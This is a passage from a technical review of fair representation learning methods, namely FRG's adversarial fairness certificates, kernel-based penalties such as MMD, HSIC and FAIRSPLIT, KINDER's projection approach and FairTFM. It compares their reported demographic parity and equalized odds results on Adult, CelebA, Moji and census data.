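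*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* introduces FRG, which lets the owner choose the largest acceptable demographic parity gap and the confidence level. FRG sets aside a tenth of the training data and trains an encoder on the rest. It then trains an adversary on the frozen representation, runs it on the held-out data, and uses a t-test to compute an upper bound on the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If the bound is below the chosen threshold, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns nothing and does not try another encoder on the same data, because with enough attempts one would pass by chance.

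In tests on three datasets with 20 training runs each, FRG kept the gap below the threshold at least 90% of the time, as intended, and returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs. LAFTR and CFAIR, tuned to meet the same thresholds on validation data, often exceeded them on test data. FARE also stayed within its limits, but its certificates were often several times larger than the thresholds. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a failure rate of 10% or less, because even with no failures the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

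### What FRG assumes about its adversary

FRG does not rely on the training adversary, but its guarantee assumes that the new adversary is optimal. In practice, the new adversary is an ordinary trained network. The statistical test accounts for sampling error but not for group differences that the network misses. If the network is not optimal, the test bounds only the gap that the network finds.

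When one group is larger, an adversary trained on ordinary cross-entropy may always predict that group, and the test would then measure a gap of zero. FRG's theory defines the best adversary as the one that maximizes the gap, so a group-normalized loss would fit that definition better.

Strict thresholds also need a lot of data. On Adult, FRG sets aside about 2,460 people, 820 of them women. If the adversary guessed at random, the margin of error alone would be about 0.04 at 90% confidence, about the same as the strictest threshold in the main tests. An adversary that always gives the same answer has no margin of error and always passes, whether $Z$ contains no information about the group or the adversary has missed that information. In another test, with a threshold of 0.035 and 99% confidence, the returned representations predicted income with an AUC of at most 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

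For equalized odds, FRG runs the test once for each label, which bounds the max form of the gap. This requires the labels of the user's task and the best possible adversary within each label. Each test also uses a smaller sample. On Adult, only about 90 of the people set aside would be high-earning women, so the margin for an adversary that guesses at random would be about 0.15. The experiments report equalized odds differences but do not test this version of the guarantee.

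### Kernel penalties

Other methods replace the adversary with a formula based on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. One such formula, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), equals the best score that any adversary in a particular class of smooth functions could achieve. Calculating it directly avoids training a second network, which could lag behind the encoder.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between any two variables. For a sensitive attribute with two groups, coded as a pair of indicators, it is the same measure with a different scale:

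$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,A) = 2\,\pi^2(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2.$$

The factor in front is 0.125 for equal groups but only 0.0045 when one group makes up 5% of the population. At the same weight, an HSIC penalty therefore constrains the encoder much less when one group is small. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, both measures are zero only if $Z$ is independent of $A$. A small nonzero value is weaker evidence of independence. In LAFTR's transfer test, a probe recovered age from a representation with a very low MMD.

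*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses HSIC to divide the numbers in $Z$ into a "Fair Space", which the classifier receives, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. The penalty lowers the HSIC between the group and the Fair Space and raises it between the group and the Sensitive Space. For linear classifiers only, the paper proves a bound on the difference between the groups' average scores, which is a measure of demographic parity. The bound depends on the size of the Fair Space and its HSIC with the group. A nonlinear probe could still recover the group from the Fair Space.

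They compared FAIRSPLIT with an adversary on Adult and on CelebA photographs, where the task was to predict whether a face had been labelled attractive. For each method, they chose the model with the smallest demographic parity gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary model's average precision, a ranking measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off. The equalized odds gaps appear to be sums.

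| Method | Adult: demographic parity gap | Adult: equalized odds gap | Adult: average precision | CelebA: demographic parity gap | CelebA: equalized odds gap | CelebA: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness measure | 0.194 | 0.182 | 0.767 | 0.528 | 0.750 | 0.845 |
| Adversary (AdvDebias) | 0.061 | 0.253 | 0.728 | 0.459 | 0.571 | 0.849 |
| HSIC on predictions | 0.019 | 0.311 | 0.730 | 0.239 | 0.116 | 0.813 |
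| MMD (MMD-B-Fair) | 0.037 | 0.268 | 0.731 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.804 |
| FAIRSPLIT | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.729 | 0.183 | 0.052 | 0.804 |

FAIRSPLIT's result on Adult is less impressive than it looks because, at its cut-off, the model hardly distinguished high earners from low earners. When a classifier nearly meets equalized odds, its demographic parity gap is close to the difference in base rates times the difference between its true and false positive rates. With Adult's base rates, the two small gaps in the table are possible only if the true positive rate for men is at most about 0.10 above the false positive rate. The corresponding difference was about 0.50 for Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's classifier, which also had a small equalized odds gap. Shkabrii and colleagues note that FAIRSPLIT's scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5. Average precision doesn't reveal the poor separation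 at the cut-off because the ranking can still be good.

The CelebA result is stronger because the same calculation gives a difference of almost 0.5, so the model was still making useful predictions. The adversary kept a higher average precision than FAIRSPLIT, so part of the difference in fairness reflects a different trade-off. All the models were selected on demographic parity, so the comparison also doesn't show how an adversary trained for equalized odds would have done. Kernels don't guarantee stability either. Over five runs, the standard deviation of MMD-B-Fair's equalized odds gap on CelebA was 0.25.

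A transfer test is more relevant to an owner who releases data. Shkabrii and colleagues learned a Fair Space for recognizing high cheekbones, using features from three large pretrained image models. They then trained a new linear classifier on it to predict whether a person was young or old, without using gender. For the three models, the equalized odds gap was 0.048, 0.085 and 0.071, down from 0.236, 0.294 and 0.353 with ordinary training, while average precision stayed above 95% of the original. A nonlinear classifier might produce larger gaps.

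### Removing directions instead of penalizing them

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) removes group information by projection. It converts $z$ into many features of the form $\cos(\omega^\top z + b)$, with random $\omega$ and $b$, and averages them within each group. It then removes the directions in which the averages differ. With two groups, the basic version removes one direction.

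In the earlier example, group 0 has $z=0$ and group 1 is split between $-1$ and $+1$. After the projection, both groups have the same average, so group 0's point lies halfway between group 1's two points. Every linear function of the new features then has the same average in both groups, but a classifier with a hidden layer can usually still separate the middle point from the outer two. A second-order version of KINDER, which also compares the groups' covariances, can remove this difference. In general, the projection equalizes only the statistics that the owner chooses to compare. Mogharabin and colleagues prove full independence only when those statistics are rich enough to identify the groups' distributions. The method compares whole groups rather than groups within each label, so even full independence would ensure demographic parity but not equalized odds.

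The tests compare KINDER with two earlier methods, RLACE and KCE, which choose what to remove by optimizing against a linear or kernel adversary. On the Moji tweets, the larger of the two differences in true positive rates was 0.167 with KINDER, 0.239 with RLACE and 0.236 with KCE, at nearly the same accuracy. With two classes, these differences are the two parts of the equalized odds gap, so KINDER had the smallest gap if the gap is defined as their maximum. The ranking may reverse if it is defined as their sum. The published root mean squares imply that the smaller difference was about 0.11 for KINDER and close to zero for the other two, which gives sums of roughly 0.28 and 0.24. This conversion is tentative because the figures for the unmodified model do not fit the formula. On the Bios biographies, KINDER had the smallest worst-case difference, but RLACE had a slightly smaller root mean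 square.

### The case for keeping an adversary

Adversaries can work where a density model would be impractical. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* presents FairTFM, a model that predicts outcomes for a new table from labelled examples in its input, without further training. The user marks one column as sensitive. FairTFM learned to handle this from 300,000 synthetic tables, each with a randomly chosen sensitive column, using a single adversary behind a gradient reversal layer. Estimating densities for every new table would reintroduce the per-table fitting that FairTFM is designed to avoid.

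On 120 tasks from the American Community Survey, FairTFM had an average equalized odds gap (max form) of 0.098 and an accuracy of 72.9% at an adversarial weight of 0.7. Logistic regression had a gap of 0.134 at 72.8% accuracy. TabPFNv2.5, a larger model of the same kind as FairTFM but with no fairness measure, had a gap of 0.145 at 77.0%. Raising FairTFM's adversarial weight to 25 reduced its gap to 0.072 and its accuracy to 68.8%. In a separate comparison with age as the sensitive attribute, conventional models trained under direct fairness constraints had a better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds than FairTFM.

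FairTFM's stated target is for $Z$ to be independent of $A$ given $Y$, the right condition for equalized odds. But its adversary never receives the true label of the person whose group it predicts, so its training pushes towards independence of $Z$ and $A$ overall. Giving the adversary the labels looks like a simple fix, since they are known for the synthetic tables used in training. The adversary isn't needed after training, so this wouldn't change how people use the model.

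Scale is a weaker argument for adversaries over kernel penalties, because kernel penalties also work on images and large pretrained models. The adversary's main advantage over them is that it can learn which differences to look for, while a kernel fixes in advance which ones count most. That advantage depends on training the adversary well, whereas a kernel penalty is computed from a formula and needs no adversary.

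Training a new adversary on the finished representation is also useful, whichever method produced it. The new adversary gives a lower limit on the gap that a hostile user could produce, and it can check the other methods' bounds. If a network had predicted sex from the normalizing flow's representation of Adult with clearly more than 61.12% balanced accuracy, the owner would know that the density estimates were wrong.
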